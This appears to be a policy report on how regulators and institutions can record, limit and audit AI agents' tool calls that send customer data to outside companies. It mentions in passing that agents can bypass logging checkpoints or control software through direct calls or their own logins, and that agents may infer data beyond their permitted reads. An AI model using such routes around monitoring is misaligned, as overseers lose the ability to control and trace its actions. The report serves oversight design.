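Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure is 1 for an outside company without a data protection agreement and 0.8 for a company with one. The last factor is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does. In the paper's example, a weather tool receives the name and full address of a cancer hospital. The hospital's name scores 4, the street address 3 and the postal code 3, so the call's total score is 10. When the filter shortens the location to "New York, NY", the score drops to zero and the forecast is the same.

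Across 307 calls by the three models, the filter lowered the total cost by 81% to 92%, and the arguments remained valid for the tools. It typically added less than two milliseconds. Li and Xu chose the weights themselves, but their filter still ranked ahead of the alternatives when they varied the weights.

The filter works best if somebody has marked which fields each tool really needs. Otherwise it treats every required field as necessary, so a toolmaker can get more data by making more fields required. A clinic should therefore write its own list of necessary fields rather than accept the toolmaker's.

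The filter's main weakness is free text. On Li and Xu's own benchmark, the standard version recognised only 43% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses. An optional add-on raised this to 74%. Asking the model to check itself does not replace the filter. When Zhang and colleagues had models justify each planned tool call, the models called slightly more tools than before, and the excess fell only when a further step removed the calls the models couldn't justify.

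The clinic can avoid much of this difficulty by removing the calendar tool's notes field from the definition the model sees and having the filter reject any call that includes it. The other three fields in the narrow booking can be codes or times, which a simple program can check, and the clinician can come from a fixed list.

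## Which records can an examiner inspect, and which are missing?

Examiners can inspect an institution's contracts, supplier lists and software logs, but they usually can't use them to trace one tool call from the customer's case to every company that received the data. Most of these records share no common number, and a few of the necessary records don't exist.

### What US bank examiners ask

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September 2026, their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Banks may have to explain where they use AI, which PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) calls a "deceptively simple question". Agents make it harder to answer because a reply such as "in loan servicing" omits the translation company, the income-verification company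 and every other company whose tools the agent can call.

The OCC, which supervises national banks, issued its own framework for examiners on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). James M. Gallagher, the agency's chief national bank examiner, signed the bulletin, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it previously called AI, so the framework covers an ordinary customer-service agent as well as the most advanced systems.

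The framework is useful to banks because it describes what an examiner may look at. It sets no expectations or enforceable standards for them, and the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it. The OCC says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, which the April guidance on model risk leaves out.

Two of its sixteen components are "Third-Party & Vendor Risk" and "Documentation & Auditability". The OCC places both under "assurance", meaning evidence that a bank's controls keep working. That category suits vendor risk because much of the evidence about a tool call is on the vendor's computers.

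Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what a bank may document before it deploys an agent and after a material change. These records include the agent's purpose, who may invoke it, which data and systems it may access, which actions it may take, and when a person should review or suspend it. The bank's inventory may link these limits to the agent's owner and origin. The framework also treats logs and prompts as new data that may need rules on access and retention, so a bank that logs every tool call has another store of customer information to protect.

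Federal examiners were asking about AI before the OCC issued this framework. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a June Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, about questions from the OCC and the Federal Reserve. They asked whether AI systems can access or infer data beyond their authorised limits, whether the bank can shut them down, and whether vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's own standards. The sources said the questions were meant only to help regulators understand how banks use AI.

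An agent's inferences are the hardest thing to determine from records. If an agent infers a pregnancy from three records it is allowed to read, the log shows only the three permitted reads.

Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that by October, US regulators were also asking whether banks use Chinese-developed technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank couldn't answer the first question from a list of products, because the translation company might run a Chinese model on its own servers. The bank would know only if its inventory recorded the model behind each tool.

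In PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026), a lawyer advises banks to start by documenting what AI tools are allowed to do, which customer data they can reach and who can shut them down. This is good advice, but an examiner who wants to find out what an agent did with a particular borrower's letter also needs records of individual tool calls, because these documents only describe what the agent could do.

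Examiners may not ask for those records often. The OCC's 2017 *Supplemental Examination Procedures for Risk Management of Third-Party Relationships* tells examiners to take account of auditors' work and perform only the relevant steps. A bank's logs could therefore be unusable for years before anyone notices, unless its own auditors try to use them.

### What HHS and RBI ask for

HHS publishes the protocol its auditors use to check compliance with HIPAA. The July 2018 version predates AI agents, but much of it still applies, such as the checks on business associate contracts and on evidence that the organisation records and reviews activity in systems that hold electronic PHI. In its 2016 round of audits, HHS also asked providers to list their business associates. A clinic could in good faith list its agent's supplier and the messaging company but omit the transcription company because the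 clinic has no contract with that company.

India's directions are more specific. Paragraph 77 requires a bank to create an inventory of its outsourced IT services, "including key entities involved in their supply chains", and to map its dependency on third parties. Paragraph 59(2) requires a central database of all IT outsourcing arrangements that the board, senior management, auditors and supervisors can review. An RBI examiner can therefore ask for a document that the bank must already have.

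The inventory may still not be detailed enough. It lists services, so a supplier with forty tools could appear as a single row. RBI also doesn't define "key entities", so the bank has to decide whether the translation company is one.

For financial services, paragraph 36 requires a central record only of material outsourcing. A bank that classifies its income checks as immaterial can leave them out of that record. They should still appear in the certificate the bank sends to RBI each year, because it gives details of the bank's contracts for outsourced financial services.

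Paragraph 47(iv) comes closest to requiring banks to make individual tool calls traceable. It bars banks from outsourcing financial services abroad in a way that hinders efforts to "reconstruct the activities of the bank in a timely manner". A bank that can't reconstruct what its agent sent to a foreign income-verification company would have trouble meeting that condition. The paragraph doesn't apply if the company is in India.

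### Eight records that would trace a tool call

The table lists the records an examiner would need to follow a borrower's letter or a patient's call through the companies that handled it.

| Record | Rules that call for it | Who would hold it | Standard format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory, with the companies behind each tool | India requires an inventory of services. US bank guidance suggests a list of third parties and, depending on risk, subcontractors. For HIPAA, HHS has only proposed a technology inventory | The institution, with details from its suppliers | MCP lists tools, but not companies |
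| Approved version of each tool | No rule names it. India requires procedures to authorise changes to cloud applications | Whoever runs the host application | MCP's tool definition, which has no standard version number |
| Approval record | India requires documented risk assessments with approvals. US bank guidance suggests keeping due diligence results. HIPAA requires an individual review of non-routine disclosures | The institution | None |
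| Map of contracts to tools | All three sets of rules deal with contracts, but none requires a link from each contract to specific tools | The institution, while suppliers hold the contracts further down | None |
| Call log tied to a person, a case and a purpose | HIPAA requires a record of system activity and unique user identities. India requires access to the provider's logs. US banks have only general security duties | Whoever runs the host application | OpenTelemetry, for the technical details |
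| Record of the data disclosed | HIPAA requires a list of certain disclosures. India requires IT providers to give details of the data they capture | The institution or its agent's supplier | HIPAA specifies the contents, but not a file format |
| Tool operator's matching log | HIPAA requires activity records if the operator is a business associate. India gives the bank access to logs the provider has | The tool's operator | A shared tracking number, if both companies store it |
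| Proof of deletion and withdrawn access | All three sets of rules deal with the end of a contract, but not with each record | The operator, its subcontractors and the institution's access system | Certificates for wiped storage media |

The rules call for most of these records at least in part, so regulators do have something to inspect. But the rules generally deal with companies, contracts and systems, while an agent's mistakes happen in individual calls.

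### Records that already exist

Contracts are the easiest records to inspect. HIPAA requires a clinic to keep its business associate contracts for six years, and the Illinois settlement over FileFax shows that a missing one can be costly. Records of supplier approvals are also common, because banks have run purchasing and risk committees for decades. Tool definitions are easy to keep. If the bank saved one with its fingerprint on the day of approval, an examiner can compare it with the current version.

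Older records can also expose problems with agents. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identities of people applying for a consumer credit product in the United States. The lender's routine access reviews checked whether the agents' duties required their access, as they do for employees, and found permissions that no job role justified. Nobody had misused these permissions.

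### Records that don't connect

Several companies may log the same tool call. The host records that the agent made it, a gateway records that it passed through, and the tool server records that a request arrived. Each may number the call differently. The bank's contract database identifies the income-verification company by its legal name, while the call log may identify it only by a web address. An examiner could match a few calls by hand using times and addresses, but not thousands.

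#### A lender that gave every call a case number

Guda and colleagues encountered this problem at a lender. Before the lender introduced agents, staff and automated rules handled about 100 cases a day, and the median case took two to three days. In the new system, one agent directs four others, which verify identity documents, fetch credit bureau data, check a payments policy and decide whether the applicant needs further verification. About four in five cases now finish the same day, and the rest go to human reviewers.

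The logs recorded the agents' tool calls from the start, but the entries had no case number. An auditor who started with a refused credit application therefore couldn't reliably find out which documents the agents had fetched and which policy checks they had run for that applicant. US credit law requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give specific and accurate reasons.

The fix was to require the case number in a header on every tool call and log each response under the same number. This changed every tool's interface, so the system couldn't use tools that didn't accept the number until the developers updated them. Afterwards, internal auditors could reconstruct the full chain of tool calls for any case from its number alone.

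Guda and colleagues also set out a general design for such a system:

1. The software creates a case number when the request arrives.
2. Before each tool call, it checks the agent's permission, the data it is about to send and the policy that applies.
3. It writes a log entry, makes the call, and writes a second entry when the call finishes. If the system crashes in between, the unpaired first entry shows it.
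4. It numbers the entries within each case, so if entries 1, 2 and 4 exist, an auditor knows that entry 3 is missing.
5. Before the system issues a decision, a program checks the whole chain and sends the case to a human reviewer if anything is missing.

The case number also makes audits less work, because an auditor can read the entries for one case instead of the whole log. If each case produces 12 entries and there are 100 cases a day, the auditor reads 12 entries out of the 438,000 logged in a year.

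Guda and colleagues prove that the final check passes a case if and only if the case meets all their control rules. The proof assumes that every tool call goes through the checkpoint in step 2. A script that calls a tool directly leaves no log entry and no gap in the numbering, so an examiner needs evidence that the agent has no other route to its tools, such as network settings that block direct connections. The check also doesn't catch an entry filed under the wrong case.

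The practical result comes from one system, described by people who worked on it, and internal auditors, not regulators, tested the records. It is still good evidence that a system can keep logs that are useless for an audit, and that a fairly simple change can fix this inside one organisation.

A case number is less effective between organisations. The income-verification company may not store the number. If it does, it can link every request about the same borrower, which gives it information it may not need. A bank could give each company a different random reference for the same case and keep the list that connects the references.

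#### What MCP and OpenTelemetry record

MCP recommends that clients log tool use for audits, but it doesn't specify which fields to record. Each request has an identifier that matches it to its response, but an auditor can't use that identifier to find the records for a particular loan. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Productionizing MCP for Regulated Industries*, a summary of a talk by Hariskumar Panakkal of the IT company Wipro, notes that the release candidate for the July 2026 version provides no way to gather logs across separate networks.

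Panakkal recommends creating a random tracking number when a user's request first arrives, and passing it in a header through every component to the tool server. The number is mainly for finding faults in systems whose machines constantly restart, but it would also help an auditor match the logs of different components. The records still need a separate case number, because if the borrower writes on Monday and again on Thursday, her messages get different tracking numbers even though they belong to one case.

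OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. The late 2025 versions of its AI conventions define fields for the tool's name, the call's identifier and any error. Recording the arguments and results is optional because they may contain sensitive data. The conventions have no field for the legal purpose of a call, the contract that covers it or the legal name of the tool's operator. Developers can add their own fields, but one company may call the case number "case_id" and another "matter_ref", so someone has to match them.

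What the log contains also depends on when the software writes it. Panakkal recommends replacing customers' personal details with tokens before the model sees them, and restoring the real values just before the tool call. This protects the data from the model provider, but a log of the model's output then contains a token where the tool received a real value, such as a date of birth. To record what the bank disclosed, the software has to write the log after it restores the real values.

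#### One log entry for an income check

The table shows an invented log entry for the loan-servicing agent's check on the borrower's earnings. The last column lists what a typical technical log would contain, though products differ.

| Field | Example | In an ordinary log? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 December 2026, 10:42:07 | Yes |
| Tool | check_income | Yes |
| Call identifier | 7f3a-22c9 | Yes |
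| Outcome and duration | Success, 1.8 seconds | Yes |
| Server address | income.example.com | Usually |
| Account that made the call | loan-agent-02 | Usually, but other agents may share the account |
| Data sent | Name, date of birth, employer | Optional |
| Person responsible | Loan officer 3312 | No |
| Case | Hardship request 20418 | No |
| Purpose | Assess a two-week payment delay | No |
| Approved tool version | Fingerprint 9c41, approved 12 October 2026 | No |
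| Operator and contract | Income-verification company, contract 2025-117 | No |
| Companies behind the tool | Payroll processor, cloud company | No |
| Operator's own reference | IV-553-0091 | No |
| Date by which the operator must delete the data | 4 March 2027 | No |

If each log entry contains the fingerprint, the bank can look up the operator, the contract and the deletion period in its inventory instead of writing them into every entry. This works only if the bank keeps dated copies of old versions of the inventory. In the translation example, the supplier switched companies in September, so an examiner checking a letter sent in June would find the wrong name in an inventory that shows only the current company.

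If the model fills in the purpose field for each call, the log contains only the agent's own explanation of why it made the call. The software can instead copy the purpose from the type of case, which a loan officer or a fixed rule has set.

Logging the data would give the examiner the most detail but would also create a second copy of the borrower's information. The bank can instead record the field names and a fingerprint (hash) of each value. An ordinary hash gives a date of birth little protection, because a century has only about 36,500 dates and a computer can try them all almost instantly, so the bank should use a hash that also depends on a secret key. An examiner who has the original letter can then have the bank confirm that the agent sent it, without the log revealing the letter's text to everyone who can open the log.

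### How long to keep the records

An examiner can't inspect a log, however complete, that the bank has already deleted. US banks normally have a full examination every 12 months, or every 18 if they qualify for a longer cycle. OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) lists a September interim final rule about which banks qualify. If the software deletes logs after 90 days, an examiner on either cycle would find no records for most of the period since the last examination.

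The rules only partly specify how long records must be kept. HIPAA's six-year period covers required policies, contracts and written records of required actions, but the Security Rule doesn't clearly extend it to raw system logs. US credit rules generally require lenders to keep the records of a consumer credit application for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision, though a request to pay two weeks late may not count as an application. RBI requires providers to preserve documents for as long as the bank's legal duties demand, and tells banks to retain relevant cloud logs for handling incidents, but doesn't specify a number of months. According to Guda and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Those duties apply from December 2027.

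Keeping records for a long time conflicts with the duty to delete customer data. The institution can reduce the conflict by keeping two records. The first contains the actual data and is deleted after a short time. The second contains only the case number, field names, fingerprints of the data and references, and is kept until the next examination and for as long as the law requires. The second record still needs protection, because a label such as "hardship request" reveals something about a borrower even without the letter she sent.

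Paragraph 82 of RBI's directions bars an outgoing IT supplier from erasing or altering any data while the bank moves to another supplier, unless the bank or the regulator tells it to. For agents, the contract should state that "data" includes tool-call logs, because the outgoing supplier might otherwise treat them as its own technical files.

### Records that nobody makes

Normally, no company has a complete list of the companies involved in a tool call. The agent's supplier knows that it hired the translation company, and the translation company knows whose language model it rents. An Indian bank has a contractual right to ask its IT provider about these companies, but the answer will only list those in use on the day of the reply. Identifying every company that received a particular letter in June would require each one to keep a dated list of its own suppliers and be willing to share it.

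Institutions also don't usually record why each piece of data was necessary. Even under HIPAA, a clinic with a protocol for routine bookings has no duty to justify every field in every call. The filter that removes unnecessary fields could automatically log which fields it deleted and which rule allowed the others. An examiner could then see, for example, that the model included a diagnosis in 300 calls to the calendar company in a month and that the filter removed it each time.

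HIPAA already has a good model for a record of disclosures. Under section 164.528, a patient can ask for a list of disclosures from the previous six years, with the date, recipient, purpose and a description of the information for each. These fields are most of what an ordinary log lacks. But the list doesn't have to include disclosures for treatment, payment or healthcare operations, which account for nearly everything a scheduling agent does. The exemption doesn't cover unlawful disclosures, so the clinic would have to list the call that sent a patient's address to the travel-time tool, even though that is one of the calls it is least likely to know about.

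The tool operator's matching log may also be missing. A company that handles PHI for a clinic must record activity in its systems, even if it doesn't know that HIPAA applies. But a hobbyist who runs a free valuation tool for a bank's agent may keep no log, and the bank has no contract that requires one. If there is no log, the bank's record of what it sent is the only evidence.

An institution can produce its own proof that it has withdrawn an operator's access. When the contract ends, it cancels the operator's credentials, tries to use one of them, and keeps a dated record of the refusal. This record is better evidence than the cancellation message, because under OAuth's standard for cancelling tokens, a server also reports success for a token that was never valid. An employee who pasted in the wrong token would see the same confirmation.

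Deletion is much harder to prove. The US standards agency NIST publishes a sample certificate for wiped storage media, but it doesn't fit a translation company that deletes one letter from a shared database, because no disk is wiped. Before a bank signs off at the end of a cloud contract, RBI requires independent assurance that the provider has purged the bank's data. That assurance is useful, but it may come years after the letter was deleted. Until then, the bank has mainly the company's statement that it deleted the letter, and perhaps a log entry from the deletion program. The entry can show that the letter was removed from the main database, but a copy may remain in a backup or with the company that supplied the language model.

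## Are new rules needed, or only new records?

For most agent tools, better records would achieve more than new duties, because existing rules make the institution answer for the companies it uses. But institutions have little reason to volunteer records that cost money and that an examiner can use against them, so rules will have to require some of them. Rules that rely on contracts fail when an agent sends customer data to a company nobody has approved, but an institution can usually stop its agent from doing that.

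### Apply the rules, interpret them or replace them

The case for leaving the rules alone is that the main duties don't depend on technology. A US bank must protect customer information whether an employee or an agent sends it. Harker's argument that examiners already have some of the tools they need fits this view. Stanley also points out that other regulations on what banks do with AI outputs haven't changed, and reduces governance to knowing the risk, where the output goes and who is accountable. Examiners could ask any bank about these things without new rules.

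The difficulty is finding out where an agent's output goes. A bank that can't name the translation company used by its agent's supplier doesn't know this, and an examiner can't work it out from logs that aren't linked to each other.

Others accept the rules but want regulators to interpret them for AI. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) warns that supervisors can treat AI as a model, as software or as a third-party service, and may wrongly assume that it is "close enough" to one of these. A loan-servicing agent is all three, because a model picks the tool, the bank's software sends the request, and another company receives the borrower's details. Three departments could each approve their part without anyone checking the whole tool call.

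In a speech published in May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, asked how third-party expectations should apply to AI tools from vendors (Federal Reserve, 2026). She also said that the third-party guidance had for too long been "vague in its scope and application".

American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* assigns oversight of AI agents to existing bank departments, such as procurement, records management and internal audit, which would have to update their assumptions for software that acts unprompted. It usefully suggests checking whether a bank can name the person, rather than the committee, accountable for each agent in its critical processes.

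Gandhi writes in *The Case for Standards-Backed Supervision in a Technology-Driven Banking System* that, by some accounts, OCC examiners train for seven years before certification, in subjects such as capital and liquidity. A standard set of log fields would probably help examiners more than another general duty to manage AI risk. Gandhi co-founded a standards organisation, so she has a stake in a standards-based approach.

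Critics who want more rules point to the exclusion of generative and agentic AI from the April guidance on model risk. RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) criticizes the agencies for excluding these systems just as banks were building AI into lending, and for promising a request for information without a timetable. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). These complaints are about AI rules in general. A more specific objection, from European law, is that contracts can't govern tools an agent picks for itself.

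### Contracts with companies nobody knows yet

Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have written agreements with its suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that this presupposes a relationship between provider and supplier. If a running agent finds a tool in a registry, the provider couldn't have signed an agreement with the toolmaker beforehand, because it didn't know which company the agent would choose.

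The Act places few other obligations on toolmakers, which usually provide neither a general-purpose model nor an AI system and so fall almost entirely outside its categories. A recital encourages tool suppliers to cooperate but doesn't oblige them to. As a result, the tools described in the provider's formal assessment of its system may no longer match those the running agent uses.

This argument holds for unknown companies but not for every choice made at run time. A bank could sign contracts with three income-verification companies and let its agent pick whichever responds fastest. Nannini and colleagues themselves treat selection from a documented catalogue as anticipated behaviour if the provider has tested it and assessed the risks. The problem therefore comes from the agent going outside the catalogue, and an institution can forbid that.

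Forbidding unlisted tools makes the agent less useful. Suppose a borrower writes in a language that the approved translation company doesn't support. An unrestricted agent might find another translator in a second, but a restricted one has to pass the letter to an employee, and the borrower may wait for days. The bank can recover some of this usefulness by letting the agent search for tools and propose them for approval. It can also allow unlisted tools for calls that contain no customer data, such as a valuation based only on a car's make, model and mileage, if a filter blocks customer data from those calls.

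A directory could also require every toolmaker to accept the same data protection terms before being listed. The agent could then choose any tool in the directory, and the company behind it would already have a contract. Existing directory terms mainly protect the AI supplier, so they would need substantial changes. A clinic would still need a proper chain of business associate contracts.

Approving each tool doesn't test the sequences in which an agent might use them. An agent that can choose among *k* tools at each of *n* steps has up to *k*ⁿ possible sequences, so 12 tools and five steps allow 12⁵, or 248,832. Nannini and colleagues conclude that exhaustive testing in advance is infeasible beyond trivial cases. Contracts with each company are still worth keeping because they apply whatever the sequence, but the number of possible sequences is a reason to use logs and limits on data as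 well.

Legislators could also impose duties directly on toolmakers, as HIPAA does. But a toolmaker may not know that it has received regulated data, so these duties work best as a backup to the institution's own controls.

### What Europe, Singapore and the Basel Committee ask firms to record

Authorities elsewhere have moved from rules about outsourcing towards rules about third-party services in general. Under these broader rules, a firm no longer has to ask whether it would normally do the work itself, which is one of the uncertainties in India's directions. The table applies three of these approaches to the loan-servicing example.

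| Authority | What a firm records | Income-verification company | Translation company added by the supplier | Car-valuation tool found at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, under DORA | All contracts for technology services | Yes | Only if it underpins a service for a critical or important function | No |
| Singapore, as proposed | At least material arrangements | Yes, if material | If material, and where possible | Probably not |
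| Basel Committee | Evidence of its risk management and decisions | Yes | Only as part of the supply chain | No |

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires a firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services, which include ongoing data services. An income check fits that description fairly easily.

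DORA's subcontracting rules focus on critical or important functions, for which the supplier must notify the firm of material changes to its subcontracting and give it a chance to object. If the bank classifies loan servicing as important and the translation company underpins it, the bank would learn of the switch to a cheaper translator beforehand. Otherwise, the translator could change without the register showing it. The register is also organised by contract, so, like India's inventory, it may not list each of a supplier's tools.

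DORA does more about large suppliers by letting the European authorities directly oversee technology providers that they designate as critical. They published their first list in November 2025. Nannini and colleagues think an agent's provider could qualify. Direct oversight would help a bank that is too small to negotiate a useful audit right.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on third-party risk management on 6 March 2026. They would replace its outsourcing guidelines and apply to every financial institution that relies on third-party services, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS proposes third party risk management guidelines* (2026). Reed Smith's *MAS proposes enhanced risk management requirements for financial institutions* describes the proposal as extending outsourcing requirements to third-party arrangements generally.

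Firms would send the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) a register twice a year, covering at least their material arrangements and, where possible, material subcontractors, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS seeks feedback on proposed Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). Regular submission makes it harder for firms to neglect the register until an examiner asks for it. But "where possible" lets a firm omit a subcontractor that its supplier won't name, even though the regulator would most want the information in that case.

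The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervision, takes a narrower view of what counts as an arrangement. Its *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025) apply to "formal" arrangements with companies that serve a bank directly, so a car-valuation tool with no contract falls outside them, though the 2023 US guidance might include it. Banks should document risk assessments, due diligence, monitoring and termination, and keep board minutes approving critical arrangements.

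The Basel Committee advises that, for critical arrangements, suppliers should pass equivalent duties to any company further down the chain that is essential to delivering the service. A bank could follow this advice for a payroll processor without ever listing the translation company, if the bank considers translation replaceable.

None of these approaches would reliably record a tool that an agent found on its own, because a register of arrangements covers only companies the bank has an arrangement with. An examiner needs to compare the register with the agent's call log. Any address in the log but not in the register is either an unapproved tool or a mistake in the records, and both are worth investigating.

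### Checking for a contract before each call

Software can apply the same comparison before the data leaves. Waghmare and Sufi built the Open Process Control Plane (OPCP), a program that sits between an agent and its suppliers (*Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, 2026). It removes any fields the institution hasn't declared for the type of call and checks whether the action is permitted. It then rules out suppliers that fail any of seven conditions, including approval, an active contract and a permitted data location. The agent can propose a call but can't change these rules.

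Most of the tests concerned failures. Suppose an agent asks a payment company to refund a late fee and receives no reply. The company may have done nothing, or it may have made the refund and lost the reply. If the software automatically tries another company, the borrower could receive two refunds.

Waghmare and Sufi tested four policies on 50 variations of each of 12 scenarios, for a total of 2,400 trials. In the three scenarios where a supplier had acted but returned no acceptable reply, software that always tried the next supplier duplicated the action in all 150 trials. OPCP stopped and recorded the result as unknown, so that someone could check with the original supplier. The same caution meant that when a supplier timed out before doing anything, OPCP completed none of the 50 requests, although trying again would have been safe.

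A simpler combination of standard components gave the same results as OPCP in every failure test. Institutions therefore don't need OPCP itself, and regulators have no reason to prescribe it. The checks were also fast. Choosing the best of 128 suppliers typically took 1.4 milliseconds, though larger requests took longer.

The test of records is the most useful for regulators. When an institution changes suppliers, OPCP can record whether the process, data rules and permissions stayed the same and whether the new supplier gave the expected results. Waghmare and Sufi generated 160 possible records, and the program accepted four. One of the four contained no test cases, so it trivially met the program's requirement that every test pass. A rule that requires only a completed record could have the same flaw, so it should specify what the record must contain.

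The experiments used scripted requests and invented suppliers, with no language model, so they don't show that agents would do better work under OPCP. The program also relies on accurate information about each supplier, and an agent with its own login to a supplier can bypass it. Like a fingerprint, it wouldn't catch a supplier that switches translators without disclosing it. Even so, the design shows how an institution can use software to enforce a rule of "no contract, no call."

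### Sending data straight to supervisors

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes that supervisors collect data continuously rather than wait for an examination. Programs running beside each AI model would monitor it and intervene within milliseconds, and each firm would combine the programs' reports. Regulators' programs would then receive anonymised measurements and event logs from many firms and look for patterns that no single firm could see. Independent auditors would run separate checks.

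For agent tools, this could show that forty banks depend on the same income-verification company through different suppliers. It could also show a sudden rise in calls to an unfamiliar tool months before the next examination.

Confidentiality limits what else supervisors could learn. Kurshan and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one record, and secure multiparty computation, which lets firms calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Both methods suit questions about the whole sector, but they hide the identifying details an examiner needs to find out who received one borrower's letter, so the bank would still need its own log.

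The evidence for the proposal is thin. Its case study concerns spoofing, in which a trader tries to move prices by placing orders they don't intend to complete. Kurshan and colleagues explain where detection methods from earlier market simulations would fit in the framework, but don't test the framework as a whole or estimate its cost.

Companies log tool calls in different formats, so supervisors who started collecting the logs now would mostly receive data they couldn't combine. Kurshan and colleagues also propose letting regulators send firms compulsory changes to their controls, which could spread a faulty update across the sector. A twice-yearly register like Singapore's would reveal much of the same dependence on shared suppliers without creating a large new store of event data.

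### Who pays for the records

Storage is a small part of the cost. The 438,000 log entries a year in Guda and colleagues' illustration would take up less than one gigabyte at two kilobytes each. The expensive parts are changing tools to accept a case number, reviewing new tools and protecting the logs.

These costs are hardest on small institutions, which may have one person handling all compliance. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Bowman has said oversight of banks' cyber risks should be tailored to their size and complexity. Singapore's investment managers' association, IMAS (2026), supports proportionate rules but asks MAS to make the principle "more operational". That request is reasonable, because a small firm won't save much work if it needs a lawyer to determine which requirements it can skip.

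An organization's size is a poor measure of a tool's risk, though, since a three-doctor clinic's agent may handle diagnoses. As with audits, the level of detail should depend mainly on the data the agent can send. The Basel Committee warns that proportionality doesn't exempt an arrangement from appropriate risk management.

Agent suppliers could do much of the record-keeping once for all their customers by providing a current list of tools, the companies behind them and logs in a common format. Small institutions often can't get suppliers to agree to this in a contract, and even large banks may find it hard to threaten to leave. According to European Central Bank figures cited by Waghmare and Sufi, 82% of the critical functions that banks outsourced externally were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier.

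The best case for a new rule is for one that would require agent suppliers to tell regulated customers which companies receive their data, and to give notice before changing those companies. The rule would produce a record that institutions can't create on their own, and it would cost less than having every bank and clinic investigate the same supplier. US bank regulators are moving the other way with a September proposal that would let banks keep less extensive inventories of limited-risk relationships. India's draft model guidance calls for an inventory of models, not of every company that receives data.

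With that information from the supplier, a small institution's own minimum record could be a short spreadsheet with one row for each approved tool, listing its operator, the contract, the data it may receive and the employee responsible.
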